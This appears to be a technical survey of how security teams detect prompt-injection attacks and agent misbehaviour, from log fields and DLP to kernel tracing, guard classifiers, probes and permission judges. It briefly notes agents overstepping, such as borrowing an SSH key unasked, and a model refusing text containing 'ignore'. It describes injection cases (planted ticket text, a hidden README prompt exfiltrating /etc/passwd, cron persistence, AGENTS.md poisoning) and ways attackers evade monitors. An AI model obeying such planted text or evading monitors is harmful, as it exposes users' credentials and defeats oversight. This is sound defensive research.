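OpenTelemetry's gen_ai.input.messages field holds the chat history that the model receives, including earlier tool calls. Other fields record the agent's name, ID and version, or the arguments of a tool call. The standard is changing quickly. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. An earlier design logged each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many entries that were hard to search and connect. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions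 for generative client AI spans* still has the status "Development", so a detection rule that works today may need new field names later.

These conventions only define names for the recorded data. An agent's software still has to produce the records, and some fields are opt-in, such as the list of available tools in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. If the software logs everything, an engineer could search for tool calls whose arguments mention the SSH folder and read the request that preceded each one. That log would also contain the key, so the company would have to protect the log as carefully as the key. CrowdStrike lets customers record metadata without prompt text, which reduces this risk but removes the evidence needed to judge a request.

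TinyFish points out that the fields in even a full record identify which software ran, but not who authorised the agent to act or under what constraints. For example, a SIEM might record that version 2.1 of a support agent issued a refund, but not whether anyone had given it permission to do so.

Prompts also don't always reach the SIEM. Exabeam, which sells a SIEM, says in a guide to collecting Microsoft Copilot logs that customers can collect metadata about Copilot activity from Microsoft's audit log, but not the prompts and responses. Microsoft, however, lists prompt content among the data in that log, along with the user's identity and the agent's name. An organisation that uses a non-Microsoft SIEM would need to check whether it receives the prompts or only the metadata.

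Cost is another reason to leave text out. Microsoft charges customers for loading Copilot records into Sentinel, which stores them in a table called CopilotActivity. CrowdStrike (2026) says that agents generate "orders of magnitude" more log data than people or traditional applications, and warns of runaway bills from other companies' SIEMs. CrowdStrike offers its own SIEM as the remedy and publishes no measurement to support the claim, but an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn clearly produces a lot of text.

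### Rules that look for effects

Security teams can also write new rules for what agents do and apply them to their existing logs. CraftedSignal (2026) published a Sigma rule that flags suspicious processes associated with AI agents on Windows. The rule checks records of newly started processes and has the standard label for attacks through the Windows command shell, the program that runs typed commands. Security Arsenal offers a similar sample rule for Claude Code.

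A rule that alerts whenever an agent starts a shell makes sense for a customer-service agent, which has no reason to run commands. If that agent starts a shell, something has probably gone wrong, whatever the prompt said. A coding agent starts shells all day to list files, run tests and install packages, so the same rule would raise constant alerts on a developer's laptop. An engineer can narrow the rule to shells that open credential files or contact new addresses, but it could still flag an agent whose developer asked it to register a new SSH key.

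Shteinberg also suggests rules about risky configurations. One raises an alert when a new agent with a dangerous setting appears on a device tied to a highly privileged account. Defender can map which cloud resources an agent could reach. In Microsoft's example, a ChatGPT Desktop agent has no cloud permissions of its own but inherits access to stored files and an encryption key through an Amazon account. These checks help a company limit in advance the damage an attack could do. They don't need access to prompts because they only examine an agent's settings and permissions, so they can't detect that an attack has begun.

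### Data loss prevention for prompts

Data-loss prevention (DLP) products already examined text, so adapting them mostly meant giving them access to prompts. Microsoft's Purview now records interactions with Copilot and outside AI applications such as DeepSeek. The record includes any match with a sensitivity label, a tag such as "confidential" that a company attaches to a document.

Besides using the keywords and regular expressions described earlier, Purview can match text exactly against a list of real values, compare it with fingerprints of known documents, and classify it with classifiers trained on sample documents. Each method looks for text that resembles data someone has described or supplied in advance. The table shows what happens when these methods are applied to a prompt.

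| Method | What it compares | A prompt it can catch | A prompt it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | The form of the text | One with a private SSH key pasted in | "Upload the key file to this address" |
| Exact matching | Values in the text with a stored list | One with a real customer's account number | "Export all customer account numbers" |
| Fingerprint | The text with a stored document | One with most of a confidential form pasted in | A request to describe the form in new words |
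| Trained classifier | The text with sample documents | One with a contract pasted in | "Find our contracts and email them to my home address" |

The prompts in the last column ask for data but contain none. Short patterns can find payment card numbers, which have a known length and a check digit, and private keys, which have a recognizable header line. Intent has no fixed format, because people can ask for the same theft in many ways.

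In an example from CrowdStrike's documentation for Claude Code, a user asks the agent to look up a US social security number on the web, and the product blocks the prompt because it contains the number. The product is enforcing a rule about data, not assessing the user's intent, so it would block a payroll clerk correcting a record as well as an identity thief. A company may well want both blocked, since neither should paste the number into a search tool.

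CrowdStrike sells detectors meant to classify prompts by meaning. *Prompt Rules* describes a "malicious prompt" detector, to which customers can add their own examples of harmful and harmless prompts, and a topic detector whose categories include weapons and criminal conduct. The same menu includes detectors for secrets, personal data and customers' own regular expressions. A customer could reasonably trust the detector for card numbers much more than the one for criminal conduct, which might flag a fraud investigator's ordinary work. Customers can adjust the topic detector's confidence threshold, but the documentation doesn't give an error rate for any setting.

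New access to an agent's loop helps security products protect secrets. CrowdStrike's collector for Claude Code can alter a tool's result before the model receives it. If an agent opens an SSH key, the product could replace the key with a placeholder so that it never reaches the model's provider. Detecting the key relies on credentials having known formats, as does the check that Uber runs on its agents' logs.

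An attacker can avoid such a filter by keeping the secret out of the text. An agent can upload a file with a single shell command that names its path, so the file's contents never appear in the prompts, tool calls or results that the hooks inspect. A DLP rule that searches for keys would find nothing. A rule that looks for the file's path would work better, but it would again be a signature on the action.

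### Pattern rules for language

Security teams have long shared detection rules in common formats, such as Sigma for logs and YARA for files. A YARA rule lists strings or byte patterns and states which combination should count as a match. NOVA, an open-source tool by a developer known as fr0gger, applies the idea to prompts. A NOVA rule can combine three kinds of test:

- Keywords and regular expressions look for exact text.
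- A similarity test compares the meaning of the prompt with a sample phrase and counts a match above a chosen threshold.
- A question in plain English goes to a language model, which evaluates the prompt.

Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*, which applies these tests to prompt injection, gives times of about 1 millisecond for keywords, 50 for similarity and 500 to 2,000 for a language model. Tasks in the test that Li and colleagues built averaged 28.5 tool calls, so checking every call with a language model, one after another, would add between 14 and 57 seconds per task. Rule writers therefore have a reason to run the faster tests first and call the model only when needed.

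A sample rule by dogesec shows how requiring a keyword can reduce coverage. The rule looks for prompts that ask for a program to receive commands over a network and run them. A prompt must contain the word "socket" (a programmer's term for a network connection) and either resemble the phrase "listen for commands on a socket and execute them" or be flagged by a language model. An attacker can therefore evade the rule by avoiding the word "socket", although dogesec says such rules still work when an attacker rewrites the prompt. The rule would also match a student's request for help with a remote-control exercise, because the language model is asked what the program does, not who may use it.

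Letting any one of the tests trigger an alert would fix the first problem, but the language model would then have to evaluate every prompt that the tests needing less computation don't flag, which is usually the great majority. NOVA would also no longer be a pattern matcher in the strict sense, because its language model would interpret the prompts and the rule format would mainly be a convenient way to write down and share the question put to the model.

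Exact matching can also miss text that looks the same to a reader but contains different characters. An attacker can insert an invisible character into "ignore" or replace a Latin "o" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. CrowdStrike has a separate detector for these tricks. A team could also counter them by removing such characters before matching, but that wouldn't catch an ordinary paraphrase.

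### Prompts stored inside malware

Plain string matching has found natural-language instructions in at least one setting. Some malware now contains prompts that it sends to a language model while running, so that the model writes the harmful commands. A scanner can't find those commands in the file because they haven't been written yet. But SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, based on a 2025 conference talk, notes that such malware has to carry its prompts and a way to reach the model, usually an API key (a password for an online service).

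The researchers first wrote YARA rules to find the keys. Anthropic's keys start with a fixed prefix, and OpenAI's contain the string "T3BlbkFJ", which is "OpenAI" encoded in Base64. A search of a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files uploaded by users, returned more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys. Almost all were harmless, and many were apps in which a developer had carelessly left a key. The researchers grouped the files by shared keys and started with the files that contained the most keys, because known malware carried spares in case a provider cancelled one. This worked but took a lot of time.

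SentinelLABS also used string matching to find text with the typical structure of prompts, extracted it and had a language model score how malicious it was. People then read only the highest-scoring prompts. SentinelLABS reports that the search was especially successful with the scoring step and turned up a large amount of malware and other offensive tools, but it gives no recall or false-positive rate for either method.

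The best-known find was MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, or code that gives an attacker remote control. It used a connection to OpenAI that the company retired in November 2023, so it may be the earliest known malware of this kind. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. In their written account, they credit the key search with the discovery, but in the summary of their talk, SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, they credit the prompt search and its language model, so it is hard to say how much the simple patterns achieved alone.

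Someone still had to judge the prompts' purpose, because the same wording could appear in a legitimate company's scripts. PromptLock, a university's demonstration of AI-powered ransomware, disguises theft as routine work: "We need to back up several files to a remote server." LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to the Russian hacking group APT28, tells the model to act as a Windows system administrator. Among the files related to MalTerminal, the researchers also found a defensive tool that uses GPT to check whether a piece of code is malicious.

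Once an analyst has identified a malicious prompt in a piece of malware, the prompt makes a good signature. Every copy of the malware contains the same text, so a YARA rule can find the other copies without a language model. Ordinary signatures may also catch such malware for other reasons. Akamai investigated a sample that misused language-model services and found that it already matched several YARA rules. Attackers can evade a prompt signature by encrypting the prompt or downloading it when the program starts, and SentinelLABS expects them to adapt.

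A sentence planted in a ticket offers much less to match, because an attacker can write it in new words for each victim. Shared rules will catch attackers who copy a published prompt, and Nova Hunting connects its tool to a catalogue of such prompts to do this. When the wording is new, the keyword layer finds no match, so the verdict depends on the similarity test and the language model.

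## Experiments that link an agent's instructions to its system activity

Hooks give a monitor an agent's prompts and tool calls, but only if the agent's maker provides the hooks, and they don't show what a shell command does once it is running. Uber's sensor reads agents' local records, so it depends on what the agents write down. Several research groups have instead tried to record both the instructions and the resulting system activity from outside the agent, and to match each action to its instruction.

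### How AgentSight joins the two records

An agent that uses a remote model has to send text over the network, and to act on a computer it has to make requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, which records both the text and the requests. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

AgentSight gets the text by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt data in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies each prompt just before encryption and each response just after decryption, so it needs no help from the agent or the model's provider. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or its descendant processes.

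AgentSight then uses three signals to link a model's response to the actions that followed:

- **Process ancestry.** If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a download program, AgentSight attributes the download to the agent.
- **Closeness in time.** An action within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response probably resulted from it.
- **Matching arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the response may reappear in a request to the kernel.

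In the ticket case, all three signals would match, because the model's response would contain the path of the SSH key and the agent's own process would open that path a moment later. Zheng and colleagues go too far in saying that the signals "definitively establish" cause and effect. A script can assemble a path while it runs, so the path never appears in any response, and a slow command can act long after the time window has closed.

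Finally, AgentSight formats the linked events as a log and prompts a second language model to review them as a security analyst would. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on one prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read /etc/passwd (the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts) and send it to an outside server, using a command that looked like a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model rated the trace as an attack with high confidence, because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

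This shows that the joined record can contain enough evidence for a model to detect such a mismatch. A single test can't show how often that happens, since a monitor that misses half of all attacks would still pass it half the time. Zheng and colleagues also report no harmless builds for comparison, so there is no false-positive rate. Ordinary build scripts also download files and read system settings, and the second model might have flagged some of them. The attack was fairly easy to judge because building a C project never requires sending away a list of user accounts. The agent that borrows an SSH key to write a more thorough summary would be a harder test.

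AgentSight slowed three coding tasks, each run three times, by 0.4, 3.4 and 4.9 percent, an average of 2.9 percent. The second model works in the background, so the agent doesn't wait for it, but the data may already be gone when the verdict arrives. The model can also have far more than 37 events to read, since a team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events even after merging.

### Whether a monitor needs both records

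A much larger experiment measured what each record contributes. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, covering harmless work and 17 kinds of attack. Each session ran in its own container, an isolated environment on the machine, so every kernel event belonged to a known session. This avoids the linking problem AgentSight has to solve, but the results don't directly cover agents that run inside a code editor or on a shared machine without such isolation.

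King and colleagues gave ten detectors the application record (tool descriptions, prompt and transcript), the kernel record, or both. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random session with an attack above a random session without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All ten detectors did best with both records on attack types that were in the training data, and seven did best with both on attack families held out of training. On the held-out families, XGBoost, a standard statistical method, scored 0.750 with the better single record and 0.850 with both.

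The averages for particular attacks show why the combination helps:

| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| A planted reference in retrieved text misleads the agent | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| An attacker manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| A tool or agent reads credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |

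In the first row, the transcript records neither the reading of the credentials nor the copying. In the second, the attack affects only text, so the kernel record looks much like that of any other session.

Ready-made rules did badly on the same data. Falco, an open-source rule engine for Linux servers, flagged every session, including harmless ones, because Claude Code's normal behaviour triggers its default rules. Cisco's scanner for MCP servers, which applies YARA rules to tool descriptions, flagged 15.9 percent of the attacks that used a tampered server and 16.3 percent of the sessions in which no attack took effect. Attackers can change a server's code without changing its description, as happened in 52 of the 82 tampered versions. XGBoost, trained on similar attacks, had a recall of 92.2 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.8 percent on these sessions.

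But some of the trained detectors had learned details of the test. The best score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, came from a small language model that King and colleagues trained on the kernel record alone. When they hid the network addresses and the names of temporary files and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. Another detector dropped to 0.662 on sessions from a different agent, largely because it relied on a count of temporary files that Claude Code always writes. A company would therefore need to retest such a detector whenever it adopted a new agent, and perhaps after a major update.

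### The argument that prompts reveal more than logs

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, argues that monitors should concentrate on prompts, because a request such as "summarise this config file, then send the summary to this address" states the plan before any log entry exists. The argument has a mathematical form. Let G be the attacker's goal, P the prompts, E what the model and its tools then do, and L the logs. Azarafrooz assumes that these form a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it:

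G → P → E → L

A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, or how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose a user is equally likely to want an SSH key stolen or registered with a code-hosting service, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. If the prompt states the purpose, it provides the full bit. If the log records only that a process opened a key file and contacted an outside address, it is the same in both cases and provides no information about the purpose, so no later analysis of the log can recover it.

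The assumption fails when an attacker can influence the agent's actions without going through the prompts. A tampered MCP server can steal credentials whatever the user types, in which case the logs may reveal more than the prompts. For example, in King and colleagues' test, the scores for the credential-copying attack were 0.976 from the kernel record and 0.586 from the application record. A sentence planted in a ticket also violates the assumption, unless P includes everything the agent reads.

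The inequality also concerns all the information a text contains, and a monitor may not be able to extract all of it. For example, a filter with little computing power can't read the encrypted instructions in Ball and colleagues' construction, while the theft that follows may be plain in the log. And when an agent oversteps without an attacker, there is no G to learn about. Azarafrooz gives a good reason to collect prompts, but a company that stopped collecting system logs for that reason would miss some thefts entirely.

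### Effects that outlast the agent

AgentSight follows only an agent's descendant processes and looks for effects within half a second. An attacker can get around both limits with cron, the Linux service that runs commands on a schedule. Suppose the attacker tricks an agent into writing a script and an hourly cron entry that runs it. An hour later, when the agent may have exited, cron starts the script, which opens a connection that lets the attacker type commands. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter would discard the event.

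Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this by attaching a label to whatever the agent touches. The system works as follows in the cron case:

1. AgentLoupe reads the prompt as it leaves for the model, much as AgentSight does, and assigns it a number.
2. The agent's process carries that number, and any process it starts inherits it.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the number with the kernel's record of that file.
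4. When cron later opens or runs the file, its process takes on the number.
5. The network connection that follows gets the same number, so an analyst can trace it to the original prompt.

Older systems also passed labels between processes and files. Because they had no access to the encrypted conversation with the model, they could trace the connection to the agent's process but not to a particular request. Bao and colleagues point out that whether writing a cron entry is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. A user might well have asked for an hourly backup, for example.

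Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the cron attack, it collected 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model and preserved the whole path from prompt to connection. A language model reviewed the trace and rated it threat level 5, with a confidence of 0.95. In the other attack, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read, and a later session carried it out when a user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file, using 126 log entries, and the model again gave a rating of 5, with a confidence of 0.90.

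Those confidence figures are the model's own ratings, and two successes don't show how often the model would be right. Bao and colleagues also infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. The inference is sound for the cron attack, because AgentSight's stated filter excludes unrelated processes.

A harder problem is that labels spread. If an agent edits a settings file that many programs read, all of them could get the agent's label, and an analyst would learn little from it. AgentLoupe limits this by giving every new prompt a fresh number and keeping only a pointer to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

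AgentLoupe added 4.5, 8.0 and 7.7 percent to the running time of three tasks, averaged over five runs. AgentSight added 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 percent on the same machine. Most of the difference comes from passing the labels along. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower overhead, between 0.2 and 3.5 percent, for a system that also follows effects through files to later processes but never reads prompts. The system marks a parent process when a marked child exits, even if no data passed between them, because a short-lived helper might otherwise break the trail. It can thus connect a scheduled script to an agent, but it can't show whether anyone asked for the script.

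These systems record and report, while *ActPlane* (2026), which shares some developers with AgentSight, adds enforcement. The agent turns a written rule such as "run tests before committing" into a precise policy, and the kernel blocks actions that break it, including those that never pass through the agent's tools. The kernel enforces the policy exactly, in the way Amer and colleagues describe for monitors that can stop each action. But a model still has to interpret the written rule to translate it, and the kernel would enforce a mistranslation just as strictly.

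### Attacks spread over several sessions

Labels can connect sessions that share a file, but an attacker can also spread a plan over sessions that share nothing on the machine. Azarafrooz built a benchmark of 26 such attacks. In one, a supposed engineer asks questions over six sessions, such as which data sources the agent can reach and what the configuration files contain, until the last session sends an encoded summary of a database's settings to an outside address. The benchmark also has 14 sets of ordinary sessions and 14 sets of harmless sessions that resemble an attack, such as a long run of approvals.

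Azarafrooz compared three ways of giving this material to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the model judged each session separately. In the second, it received every message from all the sessions in order. In the third, it received only the 50 entries that a ranking program had kept as the most informative. To make the test harder, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the sessions flagged by the first method until that method no longer flagged them. It had up to six attempts per session and had to keep addresses, file paths and tool names unchanged. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

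| What the model received | Attacks found, original wording | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, attack-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All messages | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The poor result with all messages is surprising because that model had strictly more information than the one judging single sessions. The longest input filled less than 15 percent of what the model can accept, so the input fit easily. Azarafrooz attributes the result to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages no longer look suspicious among many routine ones. In six reworded attacks, the model flagged at least one session when it read the sessions separately but did not flag the full set. The rewording also gave the sessions cover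 stories, such as a scheduled test or an approved exercise, and the model tended to accept them. The text alone couldn't establish whether the approval was real, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's work would suggest.

Joining sessions gives attackers another way to mislead a monitor. They can write lines that are harmless in their own sessions but, once the monitor combines them, form an instruction to ignore the evidence. They can also add a final session claiming that everything before it was an authorised drill. If the monitor then treats the earlier activity as a drill, Azarafrooz's scoring counts the attack as missed.

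The ranking of the three methods is tentative. With 26 attacks, the 95 percent confidence intervals for detection rates on reworded attacks overlap, at about 54 to 86 percent for the selected entries and 32 to 68 percent for all messages. The data are synthetic, Claude models did all the judging and rewording, and the rewording was aimed at the separate judge. An attacker who knew about the selection step would try to keep the important messages out of the 50 selected entries. The benchmark contains no kernel records, so it doesn't test the claim that prompts reveal more than logs.

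*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with different models. One model planned a hacking task and gave pieces of it, described as ordinary engineering, to GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts. The planning model solved 37 to 40 percent of the hard tasks this way, but none of them alone. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught about a fifth of these attacks, compared with nearly all attacks that stayed in one conversation, at the same false-positive rate.

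Their remedy also uses a language model only on selected conversations. A program groups conversations on similar subjects as they arrive. The model examines related conversations together only when a new request looks suspicious on its own or when a group has accumulated enough mildly suspicious requests. This caught the attacks about 30 percent earlier and caused almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic. The advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic, and a large provider handles far more of it than any of these tests included.

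### Asking a model to investigate system records

Selection matters just as much when a model reads system events. OCR-APT, a 2025 system, uses a language model to explain unusual activity flagged by an anomaly detector. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AgentSight's) examined OCR-APT's published reports on simulated attacks and found that the model had described routine maintenance as attacks. It labelled vmstat, which reports memory use, as reconnaissance, and lsof, which lists open files, as possible data theft. The report on one attack assigned only three of the attack's 16 known traces, such as malicious files and addresses, to the right stage.

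Zheng, He and colleagues attribute these errors to missing context. The model had information that attackers sometimes run vmstat, but not that this machine ran it all the time. It also processed each fragment without the earlier findings, so it had little basis for determining whether a connection started an intrusion or was a later step.

Their own system, ANCHOR, supplies both kinds of context. It first learns from attack-free days which programs normally start which others and where they connect. It then compares each new event with others of its type, because some types are always harder to predict. In one dataset, replacing a single threshold with a separate one for each type reduced the number of harmless 15-minute periods flagged from 124 to zero. For each flagged fragment, the language model receives the matching descriptions of normal behaviour, a list of high-risk file accesses,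 and the findings so far. ANCHOR includes only earlier findings that it rated "highly suspicious", so that weak guesses don't influence later judgments.

With the same language model in both systems, ANCHOR recovered 14 of the 16 traces and put six in the right stage, while OCR-APT recovered seven and put four in the right stage. When Zheng, He and colleagues removed the added context, ANCHOR recovered only seven. Of the added context, descriptions of normal interactions helped most. The context therefore made more difference than the detector did, but even with it the model misplaced or missed most of the stages. On Android, where the logs contained little information about normal behaviour, ANCHOR recovered 3 of 14 traces in one dataset and 7 of 18 in another.

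An investigation of a full day's records cost $0.67 or $1.31, depending on the dataset, compared with less than a cent for OCR-APT. Either costs little compared with an analyst's time, but a company would pay that for every machine it investigated.

The recordings date from 2018 and 2019, and no AI agents were running on the machines. Agents could make ANCHOR's method harder to apply, because they write new scripts and try unfamiliar commands as part of ordinary work. If the model rates a fragment suspicious and any file, program or address in it has no record of normal use, ANCHOR automatically raises the rating to "highly suspicious". On a developer's machine, that rule could raise the rating of many harmless fragments. The agent's instructions would help, since a request to find out why a server is slow explains why the agent ran vmstat. ANCHOR doesn't collect those instructions. AgentSight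 and AgentLoupe do, but they have no comparable account of what is normal on the machine.

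## Tests of language models used to judge prompts and actions

AgentSight and AgentLoupe collect evidence and have a language model judge it, but their developers tested this on only three attacks. Other researchers have tested language models' judgments on hundreds or thousands of cases. The results vary greatly. One widely used product missed 6 percent of harmful actions in one test and 81 percent in another.

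The tests cover three main designs. A guard classifier reads incoming text, such as a prompt or a web page, and scores how much it resembles an attack. An activation probe produces a similar score from the internal state of the agent's own model as it reads the text. An action judge is a language model that reads the user's request and a proposed tool call and decides whether the request justifies the call.

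In the ticket case, a guard classifier or a probe could flag the planted sentence before the agent acts on it, and an action judge could block the web request that carries the SSH key. When an agent oversteps on its own, only the action judge has anything to assess. But comparing the action with the request won't stop the disgruntled employee, whose agent does what the employee asked, so the judge also needs rules about what users may not do.

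### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors of this general kind on single English messages. Shire and Kim trained three of the detectors. On messages like those in its training data, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless messages. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

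Shire and Kim then gave it 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they discussed topics such as security, system prompts or instructions. It flagged 31 percent of them, and 48 percent of another 600 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

Detectors from other developers had similar trouble at their default settings:

| Detector | Attacks found | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged after reformatting |
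|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 86% | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 15% | 33% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42% | 18% | 22% |

The last column covers harmless prompts that Shire and Kim wrapped in a data format, padded with other text, or gave an official-sounding opening. An agent's tool results are often packaged this way.

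Changing the alert threshold would not fix the problem, because Shire and Kim's best detector flagged about a third of the harmless look-alikes with high confidence (a score of at least 0.9). A plain list of suspicious phrases flagged 23 percent of the look-alikes but under 4 percent of the attacks, which suggests that security vocabulary itself causes many of the false alarms. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained.

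These figures come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't predict the false-positive rate in an ordinary office. They are more relevant to a security team, whose members regularly write about attacks.

False alarm rates are lower on NotInject, a gentler test made up of harmless prompts containing words that often occur in injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that several general safety classifiers raised more false alarms as the number of such words rose. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8 percent of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5 percent, and WildGuard's from 0.9 to 2.7 percent. A low false alarm rate is not enough to make a classifier good, since Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard also raised fewer false alarms than most of their competitors but missed more than half of the injections.

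Models trained to resist injections can become sensitive to single words in the same way. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a model that refused documentation about how "to ignore whitespace differences" between two versions of a file because the text contained the word "ignore".

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for agents that browse the web, found that text detectors usually caught prompt injections containing explicit instructions but often missed those without them.

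A guard classifier built for incoming text also can't be used unchanged on tool calls. In *Parallax* (2026), a classifier trained on injection text flagged 14 of 50 legitimate agent actions, including ordinary file writes and emails, with a confidence of 1.00.

### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alert if the total exceeds a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites an earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers++, in which probes matched separate classifiers with a fortieth of the computation. A company that rents a model over the internet normally can't add its own probe, because the provider doesn't send it the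 activations.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a serious flaw in the usual way of testing probes. Researchers usually check whether a probe can separate the moments just after an agent reads an injection from other moments in the same attacked sessions. Kale and Vishwanath used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in the data. The test is flawed there because injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer.

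Kale and Vishwanath fitted a formula to seven numbers, including the step number and the length of the latest tool result. It used neither the wording nor the model's activations. On the ranking measure that King and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance, the formula still scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Probes scored 0.97 or more on the same test within familiar applications, so a high score is weak evidence that a probe has detected the injection.

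They therefore compared each attack with harmless versions of the same moment in the same task. The table gives the median share of harmless versions that the probes flagged at the default threshold, for six open models in applications the probes were trained on.

| Harmless version | Usual training | Training with matched harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| The same moment without the injection | 80% | 17% |
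| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| An instruction to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop | 90% | 33% |

The improvement came from adding harmless versions of the first two kinds to the training data. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of normal tool results, the new probe also caught 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79 percent for the usual probe. Most of that gain came from a better method of fitting the probe, which reached 91 percent without the new data. Some of the detection may also come from AgentDojo reusing one attacker's bank account or email address within each application.

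In unfamiliar applications, the new probe raised few false alarms but caught only 82 percent of the successful attacks, about as many as the usual probe. When trained on the same data, a simple classifier that only counted words and phrases distinguished attacks from their harmless versions at least as well as the probe did. But its threshold worked poorly in unfamiliar applications, where the classifier caught just 38 percent of successful attacks. Probes may therefore be appealing more because they need little computation and have a steadier threshold than because they identify a text's intent better.

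In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, and had a probe read the activations at that point. This improved detection of unfamiliar attack types by up to about 4 points out of 100 on the ranking measure, though the gain depended on the model and the instruction's wording. Attackers who adapt to a published filter do much better against it than fixed test sets like these suggest.

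### Models that judge permission

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether action judges can tell a permitted operation from a forbidden one. Each of their 50 scenarios contains one operation, such as a refund, in four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission. For example, an agent's delegation may be active in one version and withdrawn in another. Two versions are authorised and two are forbidden, so a judge that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time.

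Two judges made no mistakes on the 160 test cases: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasoned before answering, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies whatever policy it receives. Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 authorised operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, and a refund without permission doesn't fit any of them. Such a classifier would give a company very little protection against unauthorised actions by its agents.

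Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 queries based on public examples of formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B answered 99.1 percent correctly. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of 448 forbidden requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard denied 174 of 767 permitted ones. Requiring both Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard to approve a request removed Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B alone had allowed. An organisation with rules this formal could use the access-control software that supplied the correct answers instead of a language model.

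A test that counts only blocked attacks can also give a perfect score to a judge that is malfunctioning. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation along with its verdict, it often produced output that the surrounding program couldn't read, and the program then blocked the action. In one run, this setup blocked all 80 forbidden operations, 58 of them because of formatting failures, and allowed only 10 of the 80 authorised ones. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the model still blocked every forbidden operation and allowed 71 authorised ones.

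The best results in this test show that a capable model can apply a clear policy to clear evidence of permission. Users of coding agents rarely provide either, so the judge has to infer permission from remarks such as "clean up my branches".

### How auto mode in Claude Code works

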